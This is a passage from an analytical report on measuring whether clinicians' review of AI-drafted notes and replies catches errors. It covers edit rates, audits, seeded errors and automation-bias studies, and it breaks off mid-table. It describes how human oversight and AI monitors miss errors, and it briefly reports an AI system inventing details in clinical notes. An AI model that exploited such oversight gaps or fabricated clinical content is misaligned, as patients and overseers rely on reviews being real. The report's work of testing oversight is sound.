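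For *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* (2026), Guo and colleagues interviewed 30 Irvine clinicians about why they edit these drafts. Seventeen mentioned protecting the accuracy of the record, 25 mentioned billing, legal or evidential standards, and 26 mentioned a professional style or making the note quicker to read. These are counts of clinicians, not edits, and most participants were heavy users of the tool. Still, the interviews show that clinicians have many reasons to change a draft that contains no error.

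One doctor, for instance, had learned to write "low suspicion for lupus" instead of "it's not lupus", as legal protection in case the diagnosis turned out differently. Others added details of what they had discussed with the patient because the length of the visit affects the bill. Edits made for these reasons may be hard to tell apart from edits made for safety. Adding "likely" corrects an error that could mislead the next doctor if the draft presents a suspected disease as confirmed, but it is only caution if the diagnosis is secure. Zhou and colleagues found that edits to hedging made 3,440 sections less certain and 2,516 more certain, but the text alone can't show which of those changes patients needed.

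The supplier's instructions to the model can also cause edits. The Dutch hospital told its model not to give medical advice, to comply with the EU's medical device rules. Patients mostly write to their doctors for advice, so doctors would have had to add it themselves, even when the draft was accurate.

### A model of the edit rate

Some algebra shows how much these other edits matter. Let *e* be the share of drafts with a consequential error, *h* the detection rate, and *s* the chance that the doctor edits a draft for some other reason without fixing the error. Assume for now that these are independent, so a doctor who shortens the greeting is neither more nor less likely to notice a wrong dose.

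A draft then goes out unchanged only if the doctor makes no other edit, which has probability 1 − *s*, and corrects no consequential error, which has probability 1 − *eh*. The edit rate *R* covers all the remaining drafts:

*R* = 1 − (1 − *s*)(1 − *eh*) = *s* + (1 − *s*)*eh*

The share of drafts sent with a consequential error is *e*(1 − *h*). Three cases, all with *s* at 30%, show how the two results compare.

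| Case | Drafts with an error (*e*) | Detection rate (*h*) | Edit rate (*R*) | Sent with an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive doctors | 5% | 90% | 33.2% | 0.5% |
| Inattentive doctors | 5% | 20% | 30.7% | 4% |
| Attentive doctors, better software | 1% | 90% | 30.6% | 0.1% |

Suppose the clinic starts with attentive doctors and its edit rate then falls by about two and a half percentage points. If the supplier has improved the software, the number of dangerous errors reaching patients has dropped to a fifth of its earlier level, but if the doctors have stopped paying attention, it has risen eightfold. The edit rates in the two cases differ by a tenth of a percentage point, so the safety lead can't tell from the rate which has happened.

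The edit rate would also be 30.7% if the supplier adapted the drafts to the doctors' preferred style and *s* fell from 30% to 27.4%. In that case, safety would not have changed.

The clinic can't calculate the detection rate from the edit rate alone. Rearranging the formula gives *h* = (*R* − *s*) ÷ ((1 − *s*)*e*), but the log contains only *R*. Even with the right value of *e*, the answer is extremely sensitive to *s*. For the attentive doctors, estimating *s* at 31% instead of the true 30% would give a detection rate of 62% instead of 90%. Given how often the Irvine coders disagreed, no clinic is likely to know *s* to within one percentage point.

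Edit rates also vary by chance. With 1,000 drafts a month and an edit rate of about a third, the 95% margin of error on each month's rate is about three percentage points, which is larger than the fall the clinic is looking for. The clinic would need roughly 5,700 drafts in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting that fall with a standard statistical test. In practice it would need more, because drafts reviewed by the same doctor aren't independent.

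The more doctors edit for other reasons, the less the edit rate can show about how well they detect errors. In the Davis pilot, doctors changed 85% of notes. If nearly all of those edits were for other reasons, *s* would be close to 85%, and a fall in the detection rate from 90% to 20% would lower the edit rate by only about half a percentage point. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* describes a near-universal need for clinicians to edit draft replies before sending them, which suggests that edit rates for draft replies have the same problem.

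The edit rate is much more useful if the clinic counts only the edits that correct a consequential error. This removes *s* and leaves *eh*, the share of drafts in which the doctor fixed such an error. But *eh* is still somewhat ambiguous, because it falls both when the software makes fewer errors and when the doctors get worse at catching them. To tell which has happened, the clinic has to know which errors the doctors missed, and the edits can't show that.

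The assumption of independence may well be wrong. Careful doctors could be more likely both to polish the prose and to notice a wrong dose, in which case the clinic could learn more about detection from the edit rate than the model allows. But a doctor who spends two minutes on the wording may instead have less attention left for the facts. Only studies that compare edits with known errors can settle which effect is stronger. The model also ignores errors that doctors introduce. It is meant to show that a change in the edit rate has several possible causes, and relaxing the assumptions would not remove any of them.

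### What the rate can still reveal

A very low edit rate can be strong evidence that review is failing. Every correction of a consequential error is also an edit, so the detection rate *h* can't be larger than *R* ÷ *e*. Suppose independent readers find that 5% of the clinic's drafts contain a consequential error, and the doctors change only 1% of drafts. Then the doctors caught at most a fifth of the errors, and at least 4% of drafts went out with one. This holds even if the model's assumption of independence is false, but it requires the clinic to count every change, however small, including discarded drafts.

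The argument doesn't work in reverse, because a high edit rate doesn't show that the doctors caught the errors. With an edit rate of 33% and the same errors, the formula gives an upper limit of more than 600% on the detection rate, so the doctors could have caught anywhere from none to all of the errors.

Comparing doctors can also be useful. In the Davis pilot, the average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% for one physician to 69.3% for another. Cho and colleagues grouped 207 Irvine clinicians by how they edited. Most were moderate editors, 28 edited very heavily, and four showed no change in any section. Specialty didn't explain the differences. The study tracked only terms in its dictionary, so a clinician who corrected only doses might appear among the four. Still, a clinic whose own log showed a clinician making no changes would have good reason to read some of that clinician's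 notes.

It should read them before drawing a conclusion. Some of the clinicians whom Guo and colleagues interviewed had learned to say things aloud for the software, such as which arm had the rash when the patient only pointed, or a summary of the plan at the end of the visit. Doctors who do this probably get better drafts and have less to change, so a very low edit rate could come from a careful user as well as a careless one.

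If the edit rate falls for all the doctors on the day of a software update, the update is the most likely cause, because doctors rarely all become careless at once. A decline over several months is more consistent with growing complacency, although the doctors may also be learning to get better drafts from the software. The clinic can only check whether a change coincides with an update if it records the dates of updates, and suppliers don't always announce them.

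A jump after an update is worth investigating at once, since the new version may be making mistakes that the old one didn't. Taylor and colleagues recommend tracking both the share of notes that doctors leave unedited and the share they edit heavily, as an early sign of changes in vigilance. These shares are more useful than the average, which can stay the same while some doctors stop editing and others start rewriting everything. As the three cases show, neither share can confirm that vigilance has changed, but the safety lead can use them to decide which month's drafts to read.

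### When the edit rate becomes a target

All these uses depend on doctors editing for their own reasons. If managers demand a certain amount of editing, doctors will edit to meet the demand. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to lose its value once it becomes a target.

Axon has built such a target into Draft One. A police force can require officers to change at least 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of the words in a draft before they submit the report, or it can show a warning and still let the report through. The stated aim is to ensure that officers read and revise the draft. According to the user guide, deleting or moving words counts as a change.

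If a force requires officers to edit at least 10% of each draft, an officer with an accurate 400-word draft has to change 40 words that were fine, and may introduce a mistake in doing so. Another officer, whose draft names the wrong suspect, changes two words to correct the name and must alter another 38 to submit the report. A third officer meets the requirement by moving a 40-word paragraph to the end without reading it. The force's records will show that every report passed the minimum, because once the setting is on, officers can't submit a report that doesn't.

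The setting has some value because it stops officers from submitting a draft with a single click, and some officers will notice an error while looking for something to change. Axon's guide gives no figures on how often that happens. To find out, a force would have to compare errors in the final reports with the setting on and off.

In the model, a target could raise the clinic's edit rate without reducing the errors that get through. Suppose the inattentive doctors, who catch 20% of errors, learn that management considers an edit rate of 31% too low. They begin to rephrase greetings and trim sentences, and *s* rises from 30% to 60%. The edit rate nearly doubles, from 30.7% to 60.4%, but the share of drafts sent with a consequential error is still 4%.

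Pressure can also push the edit rate down. Suppliers and finance directors like low edit rates, which suggest that the software is accurate and saves time. Seegmiller and colleagues reasonably treat a smaller editing load as a goal for developers. But if the clinic rewards doctors for accepting more drafts, some will leave in sentences they would otherwise have corrected. The compliance officer could then be asking for more edits while the finance director asks for fewer, and the edit rate would mainly reflect which request the doctors took more seriously.

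## What studies show about edits and errors

To tell whether edits make drafts safer, researchers must know what was wrong with a draft before the doctor opened it and what was still wrong afterwards. Most studies of editing measure neither, but a few researchers have asked independent doctors to judge drafts before and after editing, planted errors in the drafts, or compared every version of a note with a recording.

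### Edits that overseers thought important

g-AMIE is an experimental AI system from Google that interviews patients by text chat. Its designers don't allow it to give patients a diagnosis or treatment advice. Instead, it writes a visit note with a proposed diagnosis and plan, and drafts a message to the patient. A doctor reviews both before the patient receives any advice.

Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, tested this arrangement with actors who played patients in 60 scenarios. Each actor went through the same scenario three times, once with g-AMIE, once with an early-career physician, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. Twenty physicians with more experience then acted as overseers. They saw each draft beside the full transcript, but didn't know whether a person or the AI had conducted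 the interview. The researchers told them to act as if they were responsible for the patient. Another 19 physicians rated the notes before and after editing.

The overseers saw a clinically significant reason to edit in 40% of note and message sections, across drafts by people and the AI. Yet the independent raters found no statistically significant improvement in the quality of care after the edits. In the AI's 60 scenarios, the edits improved the diagnosis in four, made it worse in 13 and made no difference in 43. Edits improved the diagnosis more often when a person had written the draft, doing so in 12 of the physicians' scenarios and ten of those handled by nurse practitioners and physician assistants.

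The AI's drafts may have left little to improve. In the g-AMIE scenarios, an automated rater found the correct diagnosis at the top of the AI's list 81.7% of the time and somewhere on the list 91.7% of the time. An overseer who changes a correct diagnosis can only make it worse. This explains the results for diagnoses fairly well, but not the results for treatment plans, which covered only 38.5% of the next steps the scenarios called for. The overseers had plenty to add there, but their edits brought no significant gain.

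Vedadi and colleagues suspect that the ratings were part of the problem. They point out that raters began to disagree much more about notes when emergency departments started using scribes, and that rules of thumb such as "shorter is better" may not suit AI-written notes either. Overseers and raters may also have been thinking of different readers, since some overseers edited with billing in mind. But the ratings can't have been completely insensitive, because they reflected improvements in the drafts that people had written. The raters also approved of the overseer's decision in only half of the g-AMIE scenarios, and their usual complaint was that the overseer hadn't edited the note appropriately.

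Many of the edits concerned style. g-AMIE wrote much longer notes than the human clinicians did, and overseers often shortened them, for example by deleting the diagnostic reasoning. A busy colleague might prefer the shorter note even if a rater would want the reasoning included. According to the researchers' own reading of the edits, overseers consistently corrected details that the AI had made up or got wrong. Such corrections can matter a great deal to one patient without changing an average rating.

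All three explanations probably contributed. The study can't separate them or give a detection rate, because nobody listed the errors in each draft before the overseers saw it. It does give hospitals good reason not to treat a doctor's belief that an edit was important as proof that the edit improved the note.

### Light editing in two pilots

*Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied AI-drafted reports for patients with conditions such as diabetes and high blood pressure. The AI system drafted each report from medication lists, readings from home devices and a short dialogue, and the screen showed the text beside charts of the data. Three physicians reviewed 24 reports and changed an estimated 8.3% of the content on average (95% confidence interval 3.3% to 13.3%). They raised one minor concern, which they corrected,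 and found no safety-critical problems.

The 8.3% is less precise than it looks, because the physicians chose one of four bands for each report, from "unmodified" to "more than 30%", and the average presumably depends on the value the researchers gave each band. The study reports no independent check for errors the three physicians may have missed. Even if they missed none, finding no serious problem in 24 reports is compatible with a true rate of up to about 12%.

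The physicians rated the time saved at 4.79 on a scale where 5 meant no better than writing the report themselves. Zhang and colleagues call this an "accountability paradox", in which doctors responsible for a report check all of it even if they change little. If they are right, a low edit rate is compatible with thorough review. But their explanation rests on questionnaires from three people, and they didn't measure how thoroughly anyone checked.

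In the live pilot at Davis, where most notes also needed little editing, doctors rated the safety of 356 drafts. In 19 of them (5.3%), they found an error that could cause serious harm if left uncorrected. One draft told a patient to start taking aspirin for ankle pain, which was not the plan. Taylor and colleagues collected these ratings separately from the editing data, so the study can't show how many of the 19 errors stayed in the final notes. Doctors presumably fixed the errors they reported, but any they never noticed would be missing from both sets of data.

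In the Davis figures, ear, nose and throat specialists changed a median of 34.4% of the words, about four times as much as family doctors, but reported no quality concerns in any of the 26 drafts they rated. Only three of these specialists took part, and the drafts they rated may not be the ones in the editing data. Still, the clinic would be wrong to assume that its heaviest editors receive the worst drafts.

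### Replies with known errors

Researchers at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, published an early study of drafted replies in 2024. They used GPT-4, now long out of date, to write 100 questions from imaginary cancer patients and to draft the answers. Six radiation oncologists considered 58.3% of the drafts acceptable without editing, while 7.1% could have put the patient at risk if sent unedited. The most common danger was that the draft did not tell the patient to seek care urgently.

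The edited replies were closer in length and content to the AI's drafts than to replies the doctors had written themselves. This could be because the doctors found the AI's additions useful and kept them, or because the drafts steered them away from what they would otherwise have written.

Biro and colleagues directly tested the doctors' vigilance in 2025. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, they gave 20 primary care physicians 18 drafted replies to review, four of which contained significant errors. One misspelt a drug's name, another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and a third missed the signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth dismissed a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

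The 20 physicians in PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* missed, on average, two-thirds of the four wrong AI drafts. At least 13 missed each error, and only five caught the one about a child. Just one physician corrected all four. Afterwards, 90% of the group said they trusted the AI's performance.

These results show how an edit rate can mislead. Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent the drafts containing errors without editing them, so 55% to 65% changed something, but no more than 35% corrected the error. Of the physicians who missed an error, between a third and a half had edited the draft anyway. Someone reading a log would have taken their edits as signs of active review.

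The study tested only four errors, and the physicians had never met the patients. A doctor who knows the patient might do better. The study also doesn't establish that the drafts caused the misses, because nobody answered the same messages without a draft. Four of the 18 drafts were wrong, a higher rate than a clinic would expect. If people relax as a system becomes more reliable, physicians could miss an even larger share of errors when errors are rare.

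### Does training or experience help?

The trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* tested 44 physicians in Pakistan. They should have been hard to fool, because they had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, chosen at random, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors.

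The physicians who received only correct recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received some wrong ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). These averages cover all six cases, so if the errors lowered scores only in the three cases that contained them, the drop in those cases was about 28 points. The recommendations were optional, but around 70% of participants consulted them, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

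So 20 hours of training didn't stop bad AI advice from affecting these physicians. The trial can't show whether the training helped, because it had no untrained group. It also had no group working without AI, so the gap reflects both the harm of bad advice and the loss of good advice. A clinic that runs a short course to meet its AI literacy duty under the EU AI Act should not treat the course as evidence that its doctors will catch errors.

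A simulation with 223 health professionals included a baseline of their accuracy without AI. According to the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, correct AI advice made an accurate decision far more likely, and wrong advice reduced accuracy to well below that baseline. The review also cites evidence that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong output more often.

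Experience seems to help, but perhaps only when reviewers have a lot of it. In the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, only the very experienced radiologists did much better than beginners when the supposed AI was wrong. Moderately experienced radiologists were right 24.8% of the time in those cases, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, five percentage points more than inexperienced ones. A hospital may therefore gain little by assigning review to doctors a few years out of training instead of beginners.

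### Recruiters, lenders and cadets

Over-reliance also occurs outside medicine. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues had 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring and lending decisions with recommendations from an AI system. Some used a system programmed to be fair, and others used a generic one that discriminated. The professionals followed both equally often. The European Commission (2025), which published the research, concludes that human oversight alone can't prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

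These professionals overrode the fair system as often as the discriminatory one, so override rates alone would not have shown an inspector which was which. Their overrides weren't concentrated where the advice was bad. Their own prejudices also influenced their choices, so an override could itself be discriminatory.

*BiasLab* (2026) describes another recruitment experiment, in which a comparison group without AI chose candidates of different races at equal rates. Participants who received recommendations from a racially biased system picked its favoured candidates up to 90% of the time. That figure is the highest result, not the average, but the comparison group makes it much easier to attribute the difference to the advice.

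Some people do resist bad advice. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the American public and West Point cadets were given advice while identifying aircraft. The public followed wrong advice in 9.0% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%, and both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed wrong advice. The 9.0% represents 143 of 1,592 people, apparently the whole sample and not just those who received wrong advice, so it can't be compared with the two-thirds of wrong drafts that Biro's physicians missed. The experiment also measured only commission errors. It still shows that a review can fail because people change things that were right.

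### When review removes errors

The best evidence for human review comes from dictated notes. In *For the record*, a review of AI documentation tools, O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2026) write that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes from speech recognition software from 63.6% to 7.8%. A hospital could easily conclude that doctors catch nearly nine in ten errors.

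The figures come from *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018), which examined 217 real notes from 2016. Each percentage is the share of notes with at least one clinically significant error, not the share of errors. A professional transcriptionist corrected the software's text for each note before the physician who had dictated the note reviewed and signed it.

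| Stage | Notes with a clinically significant error | Clinically significant errors |
|---|---|---|
| Software's text | 138 (63.6%) | 468 |
| After the transcriptionist | 32 (14.7%) | 41 |
| After the physician signed | 17 (7.8%) | 21 |

The transcriptionists removed 91% of the clinically significant errors. The physicians then removed 20 of the remaining 41, or 49%. With so few errors, the physicians' true rate could be anywhere from about a third to two-thirds. The comparison is also a little unfair to them, because the transcriptionists had probably already removed the easy errors. But the clinic has no transcriptionist, so the combined rate for both groups would overstate what its doctors catch.

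The physicians' share is still an achievement, because for half of the notes at least 23 hours passed between the text coming back and the physician signing it, so many had to rely on memory. They also seem to have concentrated on the clinically significant errors, removing about half of them but only 27% of the others. An edit rate that counted every correction equally would not show this difference.

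Zhou and colleagues could count the errors because they had the recordings. Students supervised by two physicians transcribed each recording, and the researchers compared every version of the note with that transcript. Two practising physicians decided which errors were clinically significant, a category that included errors affecting bills or lawsuits. One error that survived every stage was the omission of "as needed" from the signed note, when the physician had prescribed the painkiller oxycodone every four hours as needed. O'Kane and colleagues warn that omissions may be particularly hard for reviewers to spot.

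Speech recognition in 2016 also made obvious mistakes, such as "cereal" for "serial". A language model's errors usually appear in grammatical, sensible sentences, so doctors may find fewer of them today. The drafts may also contain fewer errors.

Child protection offers some evidence that people and algorithms can do better together than either can alone. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial, with a sample of 4,681, in which some child protection workers had an algorithm's support when deciding which cases to investigate. Hospital admissions of children for injuries fell by 21%. The paper's calculations also suggest that workers using the algorithm would outperform full automation. The trial measured harm to children in real cases, which matters far more than an edit rate, but it didn't measure how often workers caught the algorithm's mistakes. The algorithm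 also supported a decision and didn't draft text.

### What happens over months of use?

There is little evidence on how editing changes over time. None of the studies above tracked doctors' edits month by month and also counted the errors that remained. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* found that staff in New York started from a draft more often over time, but that increase doesn't show how they edited the drafts.

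Ketchersid, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Implementation Evaluation of an AI Scribing Tool in the Ambulatory Setting*, interviewed 25 physicians at Davis in 2025, when the tool had been in use there for about a year. Eighteen had used it. One said their trust had started low and grown as they saw what the tool could do. Another called their trust "maybe too high", but still tried to check every note. Most said they trusted the tool but verified its output.

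They were less confident about their colleagues. Several had read other physicians' notes that contained uncorrected mistakes. In one note, a primary care physician had signed recommendations that would normally come from a surgical specialist, and the reader took them to be unedited AI text. These accounts show that some errors get through in live use, but not how many or whether the number is growing. Ketchersid and colleagues interviewed each physician only once, and a doctor whose attention had slowly slipped might not have noticed.

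### Live use and simulation

The clearest evidence about wrong output comes mostly from simulations, in which participants may read more carefully than usual, or less carefully because no patient will suffer. Live studies avoid this problem, but usually can't show which errors the reviewers missed.

| Study | Setting | What it can show about errors |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues, dictated notes | Live | Errors before and after each review, checked against recordings |
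| Taylor and colleagues | Live | Errors that doctors noticed in a sample of their own drafts |
| Grimon and Mills | Live, randomised | Injuries to children, not missed errors |
| Ketchersid and colleagues | Interviews about live use | Errors that physicians remembered seeing |
| Zhang and colleagues | Small pilot with selected cases | Problems that the three reviewers noticed |
| Vedadi and colleagues | Simulation | Ratings before and after editing |
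| Mass General Brigham | Simulation | Risks in drafts before editing |
| Biro and colleagues, reported by Medical Economics | Simulation | Share of planted errors missed |
| Trial of AI-trained physicians in Pakistan | Simulation, randomised | Effect of planted errors on diagnosis |
| Gaudeul and colleagues | Experiment | How often professionals followed fair and discriminatory advice |

Only the dictation study used real notes and fully counted the errors before and after review. It estimated that physicians caught about half of the clinically significant errors, which is the closest we have to a detection rate from live use, but the technology was different and a professional had already corrected the notes. Physicians in Biro's study caught about a third, in a simulation that more closely resembles the clinic's replies. Neither figure can replace measuring how many errors the clinic's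 own doctors catch.

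## Stronger tests of whether review works

The clinic needs more than an edit rate to learn how many errors its own doctors catch. Timing the doctors takes almost no work, but it can only identify drafts that they didn't review. Auditing sent drafts, seeding errors and comparing doctors with and without the tool all show more, but each usually takes more work than the one before.

### Review time

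If the software records when a doctor opens a draft and when the doctor sends it, the clinic can compare that interval with the time needed to read the draft. Most adults read ordinary prose silently at 200 to 300 words a minute, so a 200-word reply takes 40 to 60 seconds. A doctor who sends that reply four seconds after opening it would have had to read 3,000 words a minute, so the review was nominal even if the draft was correct. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that experts could check time stamps for this kind of inattention.

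The clinic could flag drafts that doctors send in less than a quarter of the normal reading time, or about 12 seconds for a 200-word draft. The threshold should be low because doctors skim and may already know what the patient asked. The clinic should first check that doctors can't read the draft elsewhere, such as in a preview pane, before the clock starts. It should also count the flagged drafts rather than rely on the average time, since a doctor who averages 50 seconds may spend four minutes on some drafts and three seconds on the rest.

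Reading is only part of reviewing. The EDPS points out that it takes less time to confirm that a photograph shows someone driving than to judge whether the driver is committing an offence. A doctor can confirm an appointment at a glance, but has to open the medication list to know whether a patient should keep taking a drug. The time it takes to read a draft is therefore the minimum for reviewing it, and many drafts need much more.

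A long review time is weak evidence that a review was effective. The doctor may have taken a phone call with the draft open, or may have carefully checked the wrong things. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) recorded what 36 people did and where they looked during programming tasks with an AI agent. The agent's output was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes wrong with no sign of it on the screen. Participants were often highly confident when they missed the hidden defects. They had either made generic checks that couldn't reveal the fault or seen evidence of it and misread it.

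Review time can also fall without loss of accuracy. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a new screen that showed a task's requirements and the AI agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully change. The clinic shouldn't treat longer reviews as better ones or set a minimum time, which doctors could meet by leaving the draft open while they did something else.

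### A blind audit of sent drafts

In an audit, an independent reader takes a random sample of drafts that doctors have sent and looks for consequential errors in the final versions. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes something similar for companies that use AI in their own research. These companies would track defects in the AI's output, including in randomly selected subsets, and record how severe each defect was, how long it took to find and whether a person had reviewed the work.

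The sample must include drafts that nobody edited, since many of the missed errors will be there. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) describes a different approach at the AI company Anthropic, where automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of AI agents' work each week and people read about 50 of the flagged ones. Reading flagged transcripts may be a sensible way to find problems, but it can't show how much the monitors miss. Similarly, a clinic that audited only edited drafts, or only those that led to complaints, couldn't tell how many errors remained in the rest.

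The audit is blind if the auditor doesn't know who signed the draft or whether that doctor changed it. An auditor who knew that a respected colleague had rewritten a reply might assume it was correct. The auditor still needs the recording of the visit, or the patient's message and record. It also helps if the auditor writes down what the message called for before reading the reply, because a fluent reply could mislead the auditor just as it misled the doctor.

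Suppose the clinic's doctors have sent 10,000 drafts, of which they edited 3,000. The edits fixed a consequential error in 200 drafts. The auditors read 300 edited and 300 unedited drafts.

| | Drafts sent | Drafts with an error fixed | Drafts audited | Errors found in audit | Estimated errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 7,000 | 0 | 300 | 6 | 140 |
| Edited | 3,000 | 200 | 300 | 3 | 30 |
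| Total | 10,000 | 200 | 600 | 9 | 170 |

Six errors in 300 is 2%, and 2% of 7,000 is 140. Three in 300 is 1%, and 1% of 3,000 is 30. The drafts therefore contained about 370 consequential errors to begin with, at one per draft, and the doctors fixed 200 of them:

*detection rate = 200 ÷ (200 + 140 + 30) = 54%*

Before the audit, the safety lead could have truthfully told management that doctors had prevented 200 dangerous errors, which would have sounded excellent. The audit showed that the doctors had also let nearly as many through.

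To get the figure of 200, somebody has to read the 3,000 edits and decide which ones fixed a consequential error. If a doctor corrected one such error in a draft but left another, the draft counts as missed. Discarded drafts need a separate count, as they do for the edit rate.

### How wide the uncertainty is

The 54% estimate is much less precise than it looks. By the Wilson method, a standard formula for the uncertainty of a proportion, 6 errors in 300 drafts are compatible with a true rate of 0.9% to 4.3%. Among 7,000 unedited drafts, that means about 64 to 300 missed errors. With the other numbers held fixed, the detection rate could be anywhere from 38% to 68%. Uncertainty about the edited drafts widens this range slightly.

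Even so, the audit provides strong evidence against a claim that the doctors catch 90% of errors, which no edit rate could do. To narrow the range by about half, the clinic would need to audit four times as many drafts. If it read 1,200 unedited drafts and found 24 errors, the range would be about 94 to 207 missed errors.

Even if the auditors had found no errors in the 300 unedited drafts, the true error rate could still be about 1%, by the rough rule of dividing three by the sample size. That would mean up to 70 missed errors among the 7,000. Adding the 30 missed in the edited drafts, the detection rate could still be as low as 67%.

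These ranges account only for sampling error. Auditors also miss errors, particularly omissions. If they found only three-quarters of the errors in the drafts they read, the number of errors missed in review would be about 227 instead of 170, and the detection rate would be 47%. The clinic can check for this by having two auditors read some of the same drafts independently. If each finds errors that the other missed, there are probably more that neither found.

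The EDPS warns that auditing a sample finds harmful decisions only after they have taken effect, and that people outside the sample may suffer from errors nobody notices. The clinic should therefore audit drafts within days, and contact the patient at once if a reply contained a wrong dose. It can also sample riskier drafts more heavily, such as those that mention medication, as long as it corrects for this when it calculates the overall rate.

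### Could another AI do the audit?

Using a second AI system as the auditor would make it easy to read every draft. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) tested such systems by planting 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best single system caught 71 and the worst caught 30. Together the systems caught 93, because they tended to miss different errors.

All seven errors that no system caught were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. If the second system missed the same omissions as the doctors, the audit would make the doctors look better at catching errors than they are. Litvak also didn't count how many correct passages the systems flagged as errors.

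An AI auditor is still useful for choosing which drafts people read first. But estimating the detection rate requires people to read a random sample of drafts, whether or not the AI flagged them, for the same reason that the sample must include unedited drafts.

### Seeding errors, as airports do

Testers who seed errors know the right answer in advance, so they don't have to find unlabelled errors as an audit does. Airports have used this method for years. Real bombs and guns almost never turn up in cabin baggage, so a system called threat image projection inserts an image of a weapon into the X-ray scan of a passenger's bag. If the officer presses a button to report the weapon, the system reveals that it was not real, and the officer examines the bag again without the inserted image. The EDPS recommends the technique to keep people alert when they oversee automated decisions.

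Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 officers at one European airport over four years. They compared the results with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Officers who spotted more projected images were also more likely to stop the real items, so the projected images measured a relevant skill. But officers caught 79% of the real items, a lower rate than for the images. A score on seeded errors can therefore be useful for ranking reviewers or tracking them over time, but still overstate how many real errors they catch.

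The score depends heavily on which errors the clinic seeds, since obviously wrong doses could inflate it. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, recommend a large library of items that are representative of the real threats, with allowance for how hard each one is to see. The clinic's best source is its own audit, because it contains errors that doctors have actually missed. The set should include omissions as well as wrong doses, in roughly the proportions that the auditors found.

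The library also needs renewing. At the airport, the average hit rate rose over the four years, and Buser and colleagues couldn't tell whether officers had become more skilled or just recognised the images. They advise replacing the easy images when the hit rate approaches 90%. Doctors in a clinic talk to each other, so word of a memorable planted error will probably spread quickly.

Seeded errors must not reach a patient, which is harder to guarantee in a clinic than at an airport. AESIA's guideline restricts its forced error mode to test environments for this reason. The safest arrangement is to use fictional patients. The doctor receives a made-up message and record with a draft reply that contains the error, and no one receives the reply if the doctor sends it. This works best in clinics where doctors answer messages for each other's patients, because an unfamiliar name won't make them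 suspicious.

Visit notes are harder to test with fictional drafts, because the doctor would know that the visit never happened. The clinic could instead insert an error into a real draft. When the doctor tried to sign it, the software would block the signature, reveal the error and restore the original. If the block failed, a false statement would enter a real patient's record. The clinic should therefore start with fictional messages, and alter real notes only if the supplier can show that the block works even when the rest of the system fails. It should never alter a draft that concerns an urgent problem.

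After a seeded error is revealed, the doctor still has to read the restored draft from the beginning, because it may contain real errors. Buser and colleagues mention a similar danger at airports, where officers may assume a bag is safe once the system indicates that it contains no fictional item.

### How many seeded errors are enough?

If the doctors catch 45 of 50 seeded errors, the detection rate for those errors is 90%, with a 95% interval from about 79% to 96%. That would rule out a detection rate as low as that of Biro's physicians, who missed two-thirds of the wrong drafts, but it wouldn't show that the clinic meets a target of 90%, or even 80%. The interval assumes that the 50 results are independent, and it should be somewhat wider if a few doctors account for most of the results.

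Airports typically add a fictional item to 1% to 4% of bags. If the clinic's doctors review 1,000 drafts a month and 1% contain a seeded error, collecting 50 results will take five months. A higher rate would be quicker and would make the doctors more alert, which is good for patients. But because people are better at finding things that turn up often, the test would then overstate how well the doctors catch errors in an ordinary month.

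Seeded errors can show a clinic how well its doctors perform as a group, but using them to score individual doctors or identify the worst is hardly feasible. At the airport, it took about 100 tests per officer to reach a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation between officers' scores reflected real differences and the rest was chance. Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8 if the score has consequences for the person, and that took an average of 214 tests. A clinic with ten doctors would need 1,000 seeded errors to test each doctor 100 times, which would take more than eight years at ten a month.

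### Why false alarms count

The test also needs correct drafts, so that the clinic can count false alarms. Otherwise, a doctor who rejected every draft would get a perfect score for catching seeded errors, even though the clinic would get no benefit from the software. An edit counts as a false alarm if it changes something important that was already right, such as a dose, but not if it only rewords a greeting.

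In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) use signal detection theory to analyse the problem. The theory separates two factors that a detection rate combines. Sensitivity is how well the reviewer can tell wrong output from right, and response bias is how readily the reviewer objects, given the same evidence of an error.

Suppose two doctors each review 100 wrong drafts and 100 correct ones.

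| | Wrong drafts corrected | Correct drafts wrongly changed | Sensitivity (*d′*) | Response bias (*c*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor A | 90 | 60 | 1.0 | −0.8 |
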